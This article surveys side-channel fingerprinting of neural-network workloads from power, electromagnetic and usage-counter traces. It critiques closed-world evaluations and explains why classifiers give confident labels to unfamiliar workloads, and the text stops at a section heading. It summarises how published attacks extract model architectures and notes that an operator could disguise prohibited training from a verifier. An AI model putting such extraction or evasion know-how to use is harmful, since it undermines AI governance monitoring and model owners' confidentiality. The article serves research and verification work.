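# Closed-world assumptions in side-channel fingerprinting of neural network workloads

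## What is workload fingerprinting, and what is a closed world?

Workload fingerprinting means working out what a computer chip is running from signals that accompany the computation, without access to the program or its data. The observer may want to identify the specific neural network, the family it belongs to, or only the kind of task, such as training a model or serving one to users.

The observer uses side channels, which are physical or system signals, such as power draw, that reveal something about a computation to someone who cannot look inside it. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of side-channel attacks on neural networks, distinguishes physical side channels (timing, power, electromagnetic emission) from logical ones, such as patterns of memory access. Usage counters, the figures on load and memory that a chip or operating system keeps for its users, serve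 the same purpose. A trace is one recording of a signal over time. Classifiers usually work on a window, a stretch of a trace typically 5 to 60 seconds long.

Most of these classifiers choose from a fixed list of workloads, and researchers mostly test them on workloads from the same list. This test setting is called a closed world. Knowing where the differences between traces come from helps explain what such a test leaves out.

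### Why different computations leave different traces

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. It usually runs on a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip with many cores that work in parallel. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how this work produces a measurable signal. The software launches each operation as a small program called a kernel. Running the kernel switches transistors, which draw current through the power cable, and the current creates a magnetic field that a three-dollar sensor can pick up. Between operations, the chip waits for all its cores to finish, and the signal drops sharply. The signal depends on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but hardly at all on the data's values. A larger batch (the set of inputs processed together) occupies more cores and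 strengthens the signal. Once every core is busy, increasing the batch size only makes the run longer.

Operations also differ in which part of the chip they keep busy. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* uses the term arithmetic intensity for the number of calculations an operation performs per byte it moves to or from memory. If this number is higher than the chip's ratio of peak calculation rate to memory bandwidth, the arithmetic units limit the operation's speed; if it is lower, memory bandwidth does. On NVIDIA's V100, the ratio is between 40 and 139, depending on whether the data are in memory on or off the chip. A large linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a grid of learned weights, has an intensity of 315 when it handles 512 inputs at once. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an intensity of 0.25. The power breakdown in *The ML.ENERGY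 Benchmark* (2025) shows that memory operations draw much less power than calculation, so a network that alternates between the two kinds of layer produces a power trace whose rises and falls reflect its design.

When a finished model answers a query (inference), the chip performs only a forward pass, from the first layer to the last. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), a training step follows the forward pass with a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change to reduce the error, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Memory bandwidth limits the optimizer update, so the signal dips briefly during that phase.

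Training also has a rhythm, because the same step repeats throughout the run. When many chips train one model together, they calculate at high power and then exchange their results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second and appearing even at the power meter of a whole building. Chips that serve a model don't need to exchange results in this way because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, they can process separate batches independently.

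Serving a language model has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel and stores intermediate results. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token. NVIDIA's figures for a single linear layer show that its intensity falls from 315 with 512 inputs to about 1 with a single input. Prefill therefore tends to be short and draw a lot of power, while decode draws less power over many steps, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes. Decode also lacks the regular rhythm of training. A busy server adds and removes users' requests at every step, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham model its power as noise spread over a broad band of frequencies.

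The two phases tend to differ in power, but the difference depends on the hardware. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), which studies models that process images and text on a laptop GPU and a small embedded board, warns against assuming that decode draws less. On such devices, moving data also uses much of the power, and the power draw stays roughly constant through both phases.

"Inference" therefore covers more than one kind of workload. Summarising a long document is mostly prefill, while writing a long story from a one-line request is mostly decode. Prefill resembles training more than decode does, because a training step begins with a similar forward pass over many tokens at once.

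### From sensor to label

To record a trace, Gargiulo and Kulp clamp a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil, around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. The coil detects changes in the current but not a constant current. A digitiser samples the coil's output at a nominal ten million times a second, so a five-second trace contains about fifty million samples.

Software then reduces the recording to 30 features. Twenty-two describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies, and 14 of those are the shares of power in successive bands between 20 Hz and 8 MHz. The other eight describe how the signal's strength varies over time, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the window is quiet. None depends on the signal's absolute strength, so making the whole recording stronger by the same factor doesn't change the features.

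The features go to a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose votes are combined. Each tree is a series of threshold questions ("is more than this share of the power below 2 kHz?") that an algorithm has derived from labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp use two forests in a row. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second sorts whatever the first classed as AI into training or inference. The output is always one of "training", "inference" or "non-AI", and each label means only what its examples contained. Their inference recordings, for instance, are passes over whole prompts with no decoding.

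Other systems need no probe. In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022) fingerprint networks running on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers with a built-in GPU. A utility included with the board lets any user read memory use and processor load without administrator rights. The researchers cut a few seconds from the middle of each trace and rescale each signal to run from 0 to 1, which preserves its shape but not its absolute level. A forest classifier designed for time series then classifies the network by family. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, to determine whether the GPU is training.

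### Two uses

One use of fingerprinting is to steal a neural network's design. Horváth and colleagues list three things an attacker may want from a working network: its inputs, its architecture (the types of layers and how they connect) and its learned parameters. Fingerprinting targets the architecture. A good architecture takes a lot of time and computation to find, and companies often treat theirs as confidential. An attacker who knows the architecture can also build a stand-in model, search it for weaknesses and try to exploit them in the original. Patwari and colleagues aim to identify only the architecture's family, which already helps somewhat with such attacks.

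The other use is to check from outside what a chip is doing, to help enforce a rule or an agreement. For example, a United States executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Enforcing such a rule requires a way to tell when chips are training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls one such tool workload classification, which means telling AI work from other work, or one stage of a model's life cycle from another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) studies a setup in which the operator declares what the chips run, and a verifier who does not trust the declaration checks it against the chips' supply current. The verifier can use a classifier fitted to labelled examples of permitted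 and prohibited work, or a one-class model, which is fitted only to permitted work and flags whatever departs from it.

A fixed list of workloads is a safer assumption for the thief than for the verifier. Developers often use a popular off-the-shelf network, so a thief who has recorded all the popular ones has a fair chance of having recorded the right one. A verifier has to deal with whatever an operator or its customers choose to run, including programs nobody has recorded. The operator may also want prohibited work to pass for something else.

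### Eight families and a ninth

A closed world is a test in which every workload belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. Patwari and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows which architectures the device might be running. Every workload in their test belongs to one of the eight families of image-recognition networks their classifier learns: AlexNet, DenseNet, Inception, MobileNet, ResNet, ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet and VGG.

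Now suppose the board runs EfficientNet, a ninth family of image-recognition networks. The classifier still returns one of the eight names, so its answer is wrong but has the same form as a correct one. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, notes that models trained under the closed-world assumption can give such answers with high confidence. EfficientNet is an unknown workload for this classifier, meaning that it belongs to none of the trained classes. A test that also includes unknown workloads is an open world.

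Unfamiliar networks can pose a milder problem. ResNet comes in several sizes, named by their number of layers, and the classifier's training data include ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet152. If the board runs ResNet34, the classifier was not trained on any traces of that network, but the right answer, "ResNet", is still one of its classes. ResNet34 is an unseen variant, a network absent from the training data whose family or task is among the trained classes. A classifier can get an unseen variant right by generalising from related networks, but it has no right answer to give for an unknown workload unless it was built with a way to decline.

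Whether a workload is an unknown or an unseen variant depends on the list of classes as much as on the network. EfficientNet running inference is an unknown for a classifier of eight other network families, but an unseen variant of inference for a classifier that separates training, inference and non-AI work. Broad classes nominally turn many unknowns into variants. However, "non-AI" includes every other program a GPU can run, from video rendering to weather simulation, and any set of examples covers only a small part of that range.

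Website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper guesses from encrypted traffic which site someone is visiting, also uses the terms "closed world" and "open world". *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) explains that the usual open-world set-up in that field adds a class, "other", for all the sites the eavesdropper is not looking for. Machine-learning researchers speak of open set recognition when a classifier must sort the familiar classes correctly and also detect inputs from classes it has never seen. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests testing this with an existing dataset by leaving one or more classes out of the training data and using them as the unfamiliar inputs. With Patwari and colleagues' data, that would mean training on seven families and using the eighth as the unfamiliar class.

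### Counting the errors

A score from either kind of test rests on counts of right and wrong answers. Suppose a monitor looks for training and classifies 1,000 windows, with these invented results:

| | Reported as training | Reported as something else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other work | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all windows that receive the right label, (90 + 855) / 1,000, or 94.5%. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of training windows that the monitor labels correctly, 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of other windows that it wrongly labels as training, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, 90 of 135, or about 67%. The base rate is the share of all windows that are training, 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

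Accuracy can make a monitor look better than it is when the base rate is low. A monitor that never reported training would be 90% accurate on these windows. Precision falls as training becomes rarer, even if the true and false positive rates stay the same.

Unknown workloads affect these figures differently. A classifier that must name one of eight families gets every unknown workload wrong. If its closed-world accuracy is *a* and a share *u* of the workloads it meets comes from outside the list, its overall accuracy is *a*(1 − *u*), provided the familiar workloads are no harder than they were in the test. With 95% closed-world accuracy and one unknown workload in five, overall accuracy is 76%. For the monitor in the table, an unfamiliar program that involves no training belongs in the row for other work, and it causes an error only if the monitor mistakes it for training. How often that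 happens depends on the program. A monitor with a 5% false positive rate on idle chips and language-model serving could have a far higher or lower rate on a fluid-dynamics simulation.

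## What were the published accuracies measured on?

The highest published accuracies come from classifiers that identify a whole network or its family. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% on a list covering 21 families. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reports over 89% for families of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports 99% on 15 convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports 94% on 20 language models. In all four studies, every network tested was also in the training data.

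| Study | Signal | Hardware | List | Traces | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Anwar and colleagues | Names, counts and durations of kernels; clock speed, temperature, power | Tesla T4, Quadro RTX 8000 | 90 networks, 21 families | 3,600 | Other runs of the same networks | 100% |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Power and temperature | A40 | 8 language models, 4 families | 800 | Other runs of the same models | 89% |
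| Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues | Electromagnetic emission | Jetson Nano | 15 networks | 15,900 | Copies of the same networks with new random weights | 99% |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Delays in moving memory pages | GH200 | 20 language models | 2,000 | Other runs of the same models | 94% |

### What lies behind the four figures

The InferNet result depends on an unusually informative signal. Anwar and colleagues use nvprof, an NVIDIA tool that lists the kernels a program launched, with how often and how long each ran. A kernel's name often reveals the type and size of the layer it computes. The tool also records clock speed, temperature and power, which are closer to what an outside observer could measure. With those system readings alone, the best classifier, a random forest, correctly identified 61.3% of the test profiles instead of 100%. The 100% accuracy therefore depends on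 the kernel lists and is little guide to what power traces would reveal. Newer versions of the tool can restrict access to administrators, and the researchers do not claim that every cloud service leaves it open.

The list of 90 networks also counts 24 image networks twice, because they exist in both PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main software frameworks for neural networks. Of the 90, 60 run in PyTorch and 30 in TensorFlow. The basic test used the 60 PyTorch networks. For each network and GPU, the researchers recorded 20 profiles, each summarizing ten inferences on an all-zero input. They trained on 75% of the profiles and tested on the rest, making sure that every network appeared in both parts.

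Later tests kept the same list but varied the conditions. The forest still scored 100% when the networks had a new final layer, and again after pruning, which removes less important weights. The pruning test was mild, because the method sets individual weights to zero and normally leaves the size of each layer unchanged. Changing the hardware or software lowered accuracy far more. When the forest was trained on one GPU and tested on the other, its accuracy was 42.5% or 45.3%, depending on the direction, although both GPUs belong to the same NVIDIA generation. The best classifier in that test reached 71% to 75%. When classifiers were trained on PyTorch and tested on TensorFlow, or the reverse, none exceeded 64.1%, as the two frameworks launch largely different kernels. The best classifier across GPUs still identified the right family about 96% of the time.

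A part of the InferNet paper about "future architectures" covers how easily an attacker can record a new network and retrain the classifier. The new network joins the list before the test, so this part does not test the classifier on unfamiliar networks.

Chaudhuri and colleagues used much poorer signals. They read the GPU's power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes, and let the chip cool to 28°C before each recording. They recorded each model 100 times, split the data 80:20 between training and testing, and checked the classifier by cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Accuracy averaged 89% over five rounds and reached 95% in the best round. For eight image transformers, also in four families, it averaged 84.75%.

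"Family" means little in this test because four of the eight language models are T5 models, two are Meta's, and the Google and MarianMT families have one each. Recognising either of the last two families is the same as recognising one model, so no split of the data could show whether the classifier had learned anything that other members would share. T5 also supplies half the traces, so a classifier that always predicted "T5" would be right half the time.

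The study's 100% scores for architectural details should be read in a similar way. One is for predicting the number of attention heads, the parallel units that a transformer layer uses to relate parts of its input to one another. The four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, so predicting the number of heads amounts to picking one of four known models. A fifth model with 24 heads would have no correct label.

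Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues separated their data more carefully. They made eight copies of each network with different random weights, using five for training and validation and three for testing. The classifier's 99% accuracy on 900 test traces shows that it did not depend on a particular set of weights. But the copies had identical layers, and the researchers observe that weights barely affect the trace, so the result does not show that the classifier could handle a different design. All the traces came from a single board.

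Their description of the traces suggests why a longer list of networks might be harder to tell apart. Networks of the same family produced similar patterns but could be distinguished by their running times. Even among these 15, some running times were close. NASNetMobile took about as long as EfficientNetB4, although its pattern looked different. A network outside the list could match a listed one in both pattern and running time. The researchers assume the attacker knows that one of the 15 is running, and they say the attack fails on any other architecture until the attacker has recorded it too.

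Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified models running on the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU and moves frequently used blocks of memory ("pages") from one to the other. One user's program can detect delays in this process that another user's model causes. The 94% accuracy comes from cross-validation on 100 traces per model. When the researchers trained on a machine at one cloud provider and tested on a machine at another, accuracy was 72% for the same 20 models. The second test also used different driver versions, different features and a different classifier, so the new machine may not explain the whole gap.

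*Memory DisOrder* (2026) describes a smaller test of the same kind. It distinguishes five architectures by changes in the order in which memory operations take effect, with over 80% accuracy on most devices. The researchers collected 4,000 observations for each, but the classifier could only output one of the five architectures.

### Who tested anything outside the list?

None of the four studies in the table included unfamiliar material in its tests. Patwari and colleagues tried unseen variants on their Jetson boards, and some systems that detect training have been tested on unfamiliar programs. Two further studies included unfamiliar material, but they measure radio traffic rather than anything a chip emits. Both concern federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send their updates over a network.

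*FLARE* (2025) describes a classifier that decides from encrypted Wi-Fi traffic whether a device is training a convolutional network. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (2026) reports that the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.992 when the test contained only familiar architectures. When the test also included architectures the classifier had never seen, it still found all the convolutional networks, but its precision averaged only 0.85 because some of the unfamiliar models produced traffic similar to theirs.

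*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) classifies devices on a 5G network as convolutional, recurrent or transformer, using the unencrypted messages with which a base station schedules each device's transmissions. The average F1 score on these three families was 0.930. In the open-world test, the classifier rejected a window if its highest class probability fell below a threshold, set so that about 90% of familiar windows would pass. It rejected only 11.1% of unfamiliar windows, barely more than the roughly 10% of familiar windows it rejected by design.

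The unfamiliar material consisted of background traffic and "unseen model variants", and the researchers counted every acceptance as an error. If some of the variants belonged to the three trained families, the classifier may have named their family correctly, and the 11.1% would then mix unknown workloads with new variants of known families.

### Levels of held-out data

All of these studies tested their classifiers on data held out from training, but the meaning of each score depends on what the researchers held out. The table runs from the weakest separation between training and test data to the strongest.

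| Level | Kept out of training | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Some traces or windows, while others from the same run stay in | These particular runs differ from one another |
| Run | Whole runs of familiar networks | The classifier will recognise the same networks again on the same set-up |
| Variant | Whole networks from familiar families | It also recognises close relatives of the networks it knows |
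| Family | Whole families | Broad classes such as "inference" hold across designs; a classifier that names families can at best decline to answer |
| Task | Whole kinds of work, such as speech recognition or weather simulation | Broad classes hold for kinds of work the researchers did not record for training |
| Independent corpus | Everything the first team recorded; another team chooses the workloads and records them on its own machines | The result does not depend on one team's choices and equipment |

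At the trace level, a classifier can succeed while learning little about the network. Two windows from the same run share the chip's temperature, the background programs and the position of the probe, so if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the classifier can match them by those traits. Overlapping windows make this easier. Shuvo and colleagues, for example, slide a five-minute window along each device's traffic and treat every position as an independent observation.

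*RouteScan* (2026), which tried to infer sensitive details of users' prompts from a GPU's usage counters, shows how a stricter split can change a conclusion. It compared a random split with one that leaves out a whole group of data at a time, and concluded that "apparent predictability is often a byproduct of dataset bias". Some signal remained for broad medical categories, but it was too weak to be of much practical use.

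Most of the headline figures are run-level results. InferNet's profiles come from repeated executions of the same networks, and Energon's traces come from repeated recordings of the same models. The Jetson Nano study also uses new weights, but it doesn't reach the variant level because the architectures stay the same. Such scores support predictions about new recordings of a listed network on the same equipment, but not about networks outside the list.

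Researchers can change the machine and keep the networks, or the reverse, so a study need not follow the levels in order. The tests across GPUs and cloud providers moved partway towards an independent corpus without testing new variants or families. Accuracy fell by 20 points or more even though the correct network was always among the candidates, so a classifier may struggle on new equipment even when the network is familiar.

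### Why the number of workloads matters more than the number of traces

Suppose a classifier meets 25 workloads that were not in its training data and gets every one right. Its true error rate, the share of all such workloads it would get wrong, need not be zero. If that rate is *p* and the 25 are independent draws, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>25</sup>. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which this chance drops to 5%:

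*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/25</sup> ≈ 0.113

A perfect score on 25 workloads is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%. A single mistake would raise that limit to about 18%. With no mistakes, the limit is about 18% for 15 workloads and about 5% for 60. To bring it below 1%, the classifier would have to identify 299 workloads without a mistake.

Recording each workload more often doesn't solve the problem, because the formula requires independent results, and a classifier tends to get traces of the same workload right or wrong together. If it mistakes a certain fluid-dynamics program for training, it will probably make the same mistake on the program's next trace. The formula gives a limit of 0.12% for 2,500 results (100 traces of each of the 25 workloads), but that limit isn't valid when the results are not independent.

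A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much the extra traces are worth. For *n* workloads with *m* traces each, the effective number of independent results is

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between results on traces of the same workload. At *ρ* = 0, every trace counts in full. At *ρ* = 1, all traces of a workload are right or wrong together, and only the *n* workloads count. With 25 workloads, 100 traces each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,500 traces are worth about 50 independent results. More traces would barely help, because the number can never exceed *n*/*ρ*, which here is also 50.

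InferNet offers some evidence that repeated recordings of the same network add little. Anwar and colleagues found that most of their classifiers did as well with one training profile per network as with 20, because repeated runs often produced identical profiles. Power and electromagnetic traces are noisier, so repeats are more useful for learning the noise, but they still contain no information about how a different network behaves.

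When estimating an error rate on new workloads, *n* is the number of workloads missing from the training data, which is zero in all four studies in the first table. Their closed-world scores therefore give no bound on how often the classifiers would fail on new networks, whether a study recorded 800 traces or 15,900.

The calculation also assumes that the workloads are a random sample of those the classifier will meet in use. Researchers choose theirs by hand, usually from public collections of popular models. The 15 networks on the Jetson Nano are seven EfficientNets, six of which are enlarged versions of the first, four MobileNets, three DenseNets and NASNetMobile. If the classifier gets whole families right or wrong together, the 15 may be worth little more than four independent examples, and four perfect results would leave a limit of 53%. Choosing by hand can also bias the result in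 a way that no formula corrects, for instance if popular networks are easier to classify. For a verifier, even the population is unclear, because an operator can choose what to run after learning how the classifier works.

### What closed-world tests are good for

A closed-world test can show that a signal carries information. Guessing among 15 equally common networks would give an accuracy of 6.7%, so 99% on 900 traces can't be luck. This conclusion doesn't depend on how other networks behave, but it does require that the recordings differ only in the network, not in room temperature or the day of recording, which is why Chaudhuri and colleagues let the chip cool between recordings. Showing that the signal carries information may be enough for a security warning. When they reported their findings to NVIDIA, the company replied that telemetry should be switched off in more sensitive deployments.

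A fixed list can also be realistic for an attacker, since so many deployed networks are off-the-shelf designs. In their survey, Horváth and colleagues note that every method they reviewed for recovering an architecture assumes a common configuration, and they defend the assumption as correct in most cases. But their own measurements show how it can fail. Many methods assume that convolutional filters are square. When they recorded one layer with 1×4 filters and another with 2×2 filters, the traces looked very similar at first glance, with only a slight difference in timing. An attacker who considered only square filters could easily mistake the first layer for the second.

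The other use is to compare methods, provided they run on the same data. Anwar and colleagues compare their 100% accuracy with the 96.5% to 100% reported by six earlier studies, on lists of 5 to 20 networks. Readers can't rank the methods by these figures, because the studies differ in signal, hardware and networks, and guessing would be right 20% of the time on a list of 5 but only about 1% on a list of 90. Shuvo and colleagues make a more informative comparison. They adapted FLARE's statistical features to their own 5G recordings and obtained an average F1 score of 0.834, against 0.930 for their full method. Because the recordings and the three families were the same, the difference reflects the methods, at least for those families.

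## Why does a classifier give a confident answer about a workload it has never seen?

A classifier treats each trace as a point in a space with one dimension per feature (30 for Gargiulo and Kulp's detector). Training draws boundaries that separate the points of different workloads. These boundaries divide the whole space, including the large parts where no training trace lies, and an ordinary classifier has no region for "none of these".

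A classifier gives an unfamiliar workload the label of whichever region its trace falls in. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* makes this point about neural networks, whose closed design forces them to choose one of the known classes. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector can force this choice twice. If the first forest classifies a weather simulation as AI, the second must label it as training or inference.

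This explains why there is always an answer. Whether the answer comes with high confidence depends on how the classifier computes confidence.

### What confidence measures

A neural network used as a classifier computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into shares with a formula called softmax. If *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the score for label *k*, its share is

*p*<sub>*k*</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>*k*</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*s*<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*s*<sub>*K*</sub></sup>)

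The shares always sum to one, and the largest usually serves as the classifier's confidence. It depends only on the gaps between the scores. Scores of 10, 2 and 1 give the first label 99.95%, and so do scores of −90, −98 and −99. If a score reflects how well a workload fits the trace, one good fit and two poor ones can therefore produce the same confidence as three very poor fits, one of which is slightly better than the others. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score, which shows which known class explains the input best but not whether any of them explains it well.

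An invented example with two features shows the difference. The features are the strength of the signal's repeating rhythm and the share of its power at high frequencies. Both are scaled so that traces of any one workload scatter around their centre in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The classifier distinguishes three equally common workloads: language-model serving, centred at (0, 0); training, centred at (3, 0); and video rendering, centred at (0, 3). Its score for each workload is minus half the squared distance from the trace to that workload's centre. Softmax turns these scores into exactly the right probabilities, provided that the trace comes from one of the three workloads.

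| Trace | Position | Distance from the training centre | Confidence in "training" | Share of real training traces at least this far out |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical training trace | (3, 0) | 0 | 98.9% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar fluid-dynamics simulation | (8, 2) | 5.4 | 99.999998% | 0.00005% |
| Trace midway between the three centres | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.1 | 33.3% | 10.5% |

The simulation repeats the same calculation at every time step, so its rhythm is even stronger than that of training. Only about one real training trace in two million would lie as far from the centre of the training class, yet the classifier is more confident about the simulation than about the most typical training trace. This is because each step to the right multiplies the odds of training over serving by e<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, however far the trace has already moved from the data. The trace in the middle is much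 closer to all three centres but gets only 33%, because it is equally far from each.

Confidence measures how strongly the classifier prefers one label to the rest, so an unfamiliar trace can score high or low depending on the direction in which it differs from the known ones. *Learning and the Unknown* summarizes the problem as "uncertain is not unknown". A simulation at (8, 8) would also be far from all the known traces, but it would get about 50% for each of training and rendering because it lies on the boundary between them.

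### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a network built from linear and ReLU layers approaches 100% confidence in some label as its input moves outward in almost any direction. Such a network divides the feature space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the features. A point moving outward in a straight line eventually enters a region with no outer edge and stays there, and from then on the gaps between the scores keep growing. The proof requires only the weak condition that no two labels' scores have the same slope in a region. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't help because the gaps still grow without limit.

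The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but many trace features are bounded. Shares of the signal's power lie between 0 and 1, as do Patwari and colleagues' rescaled signals. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images either, because pixel values have a fixed range. A bounded space can still contain large empty areas, but a network's confidence there has to be measured experimentally.

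Random forests, which Gargiulo and Kulp and several other fingerprinting studies use, have a related weakness. A decision tree's thresholds divide the feature space into boxes. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) explains that a box can extend to infinity on some sides, and that the forest's output is constant within each region where boxes from its trees overlap. Suppose a tree in the example above first tests whether the rhythm is stronger than 1.5, and stops there if it is. If the tree was fitted to 100 traces of each workload, about 93 training traces, 7 serving traces and 7 rendering traces would be above the threshold. The tree then gives "training" a share of 93/107, or 87%, for every trace above the threshold, whether its rhythm is 2 or 2,000.

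A real tree has more splits, but it has a finite number of thresholds, and its output doesn't change beyond the last one. In *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) attribute forests' overconfidence to the boxes at the edge of the training data, which also cover everything further out, so a distant point gets the class shares found at the edge. In simulations with two features, they trained classifiers on points from a square and measured their confidence over a square twice as wide. Both forests and ReLU networks were overconfident outside the original square. Unlike a network's confidence, a forest's stops rising once the point has passed the last threshold.

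Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero and the confidence approaches an even split between the labels. *The Mondrian Process for Machine Learning* (2015) describes a kind of random forest that likewise falls back on its starting assumptions far from the data. High confidence far from the training data therefore depends on the classifier's design. However, even a classifier with evenly split confidence returns a label unless it has a way to decline.

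### Open-space risk

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), gave the problem its first formal definition. They call the part of the feature space far from any known example "open space", and they measure how much of it a classifier claims for a class. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, *O* the open space, and *S* a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples. The open-space risk is

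*R*<sub>*O*</sub>(*f*) = ∫<sub>*O*</sub> *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫<sub>*S*</sub> *f*(*x*) d*x*

Open-space risk is the share of the region labelled as a class that lies far from the training data. Scheirer and colleagues work it out for a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary and leaves the widest possible gap between them. The classifier gives the same label to everything on one side of the boundary, however far it is from the data. If the training examples lie in a ball of radius *r* inside a larger ball *S* of radius *R*, the risk is approximately 1 − (*r*/*R*)<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of features. When *S* is twice as wide as the data, the risk is 75% with two features. With 30 features, all but about a billionth of the labelled region in *S* is open space.

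Scheirer and colleagues then define open set recognition as the search for a classifier that minimises

*R*<sub>*O*</sub>(*f*) + *λR*<sub>*E*</sub>(*f*)

where *R*<sub>*E*</sub> measures the errors on the training data and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Ordinary training tries to reduce only the errors. It has no reason to prefer a boundary that encloses the training traces closely to one that claims half the space, if both sort those traces equally well. Closed-world tests can't tell the two boundaries apart either, as long as the test traces fall close to the training traces.

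The risk is measured as a volume, however, and real workloads don't spread evenly through a feature space. A classifier can assign known labels throughout a large empty region without making mistakes there if no program ever produces such a trace. Even with tight boundaries around its training data, it can make many mistakes if unfamiliar programs fall inside them. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one theoretical possibility, and point out that a more precise one would need assumptions about how common the unknown classes are and what they look like.

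### Openness, and what it leaves out

The same paper introduces a second measure, openness, which describes the task instead of the classifier:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the classifier should identify, and the test classes also include the unfamiliar ones. A closed task has an openness of 0. If a classifier learns eight network families, has to identify those eight and encounters 20 in total during use, its openness is 1 − √(16/28), or about 0.24. If it encounters only one new family, such as EfficientNet alongside Patwari and colleagues' eight, its openness is 0.03. For comparison, *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) lists openness values for standard image benchmarks that range from 0.13, with six known and four unknown classes, to 0.63, with four known and 50 unknown.

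The result depends on which classes count as targets. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, report that most studies use the training classes, as in the calculation above. Scheirer and colleagues seem to count all 88 classes as targets in one experiment. They vary the number of negative classes available in training from 30 to 3 and report an openness of 42% to 82%, which matches the formula under that count. Eight families out of 20 would then have an openness of 0.37. Geng and colleagues also show that the formula can give a negative value, for example with 10 training classes, 15 test classes and 3 targets. Their corrected version replaces the target classes with the training classes, which again gives 0.24 for eight families out of 20.

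A verifier can't compute openness without deciding how many classes there are. "Non-AI" might be one class or thousands, and Scheirer and colleagues expect openness to approach 100% for almost any unconstrained real-world problem. The formula also doesn't include how often each class occurs. With eight known families and one new one, openness is 3% even if the new family accounts for nearly everything the chip runs.

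The most important thing openness omits is how similar the new classes are to the old. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested this with image classifiers that had learned 1,000 classes. They chose two sets of unfamiliar classes, one close in meaning to the known classes and one distant. Each set had 1,000 classes, so openness was 0.18 in both tests. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. AUROC was 5 to 6 percentage points lower for the similar set. In a separate test with randomly chosen unfamiliar classes, increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 0.18 to 0.59 but lowered performance by only about 0.6%.

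A classifier matches workloads by their traces, and programs with different purposes can have similar traces. Two copies of ResNet50, one trained to recognise tumours and the other to recognise birds, run almost the same sequence of operations. A simulation and a training run also serve different purposes, but both repeat a fixed step.

### Fifty words and the words outside the list

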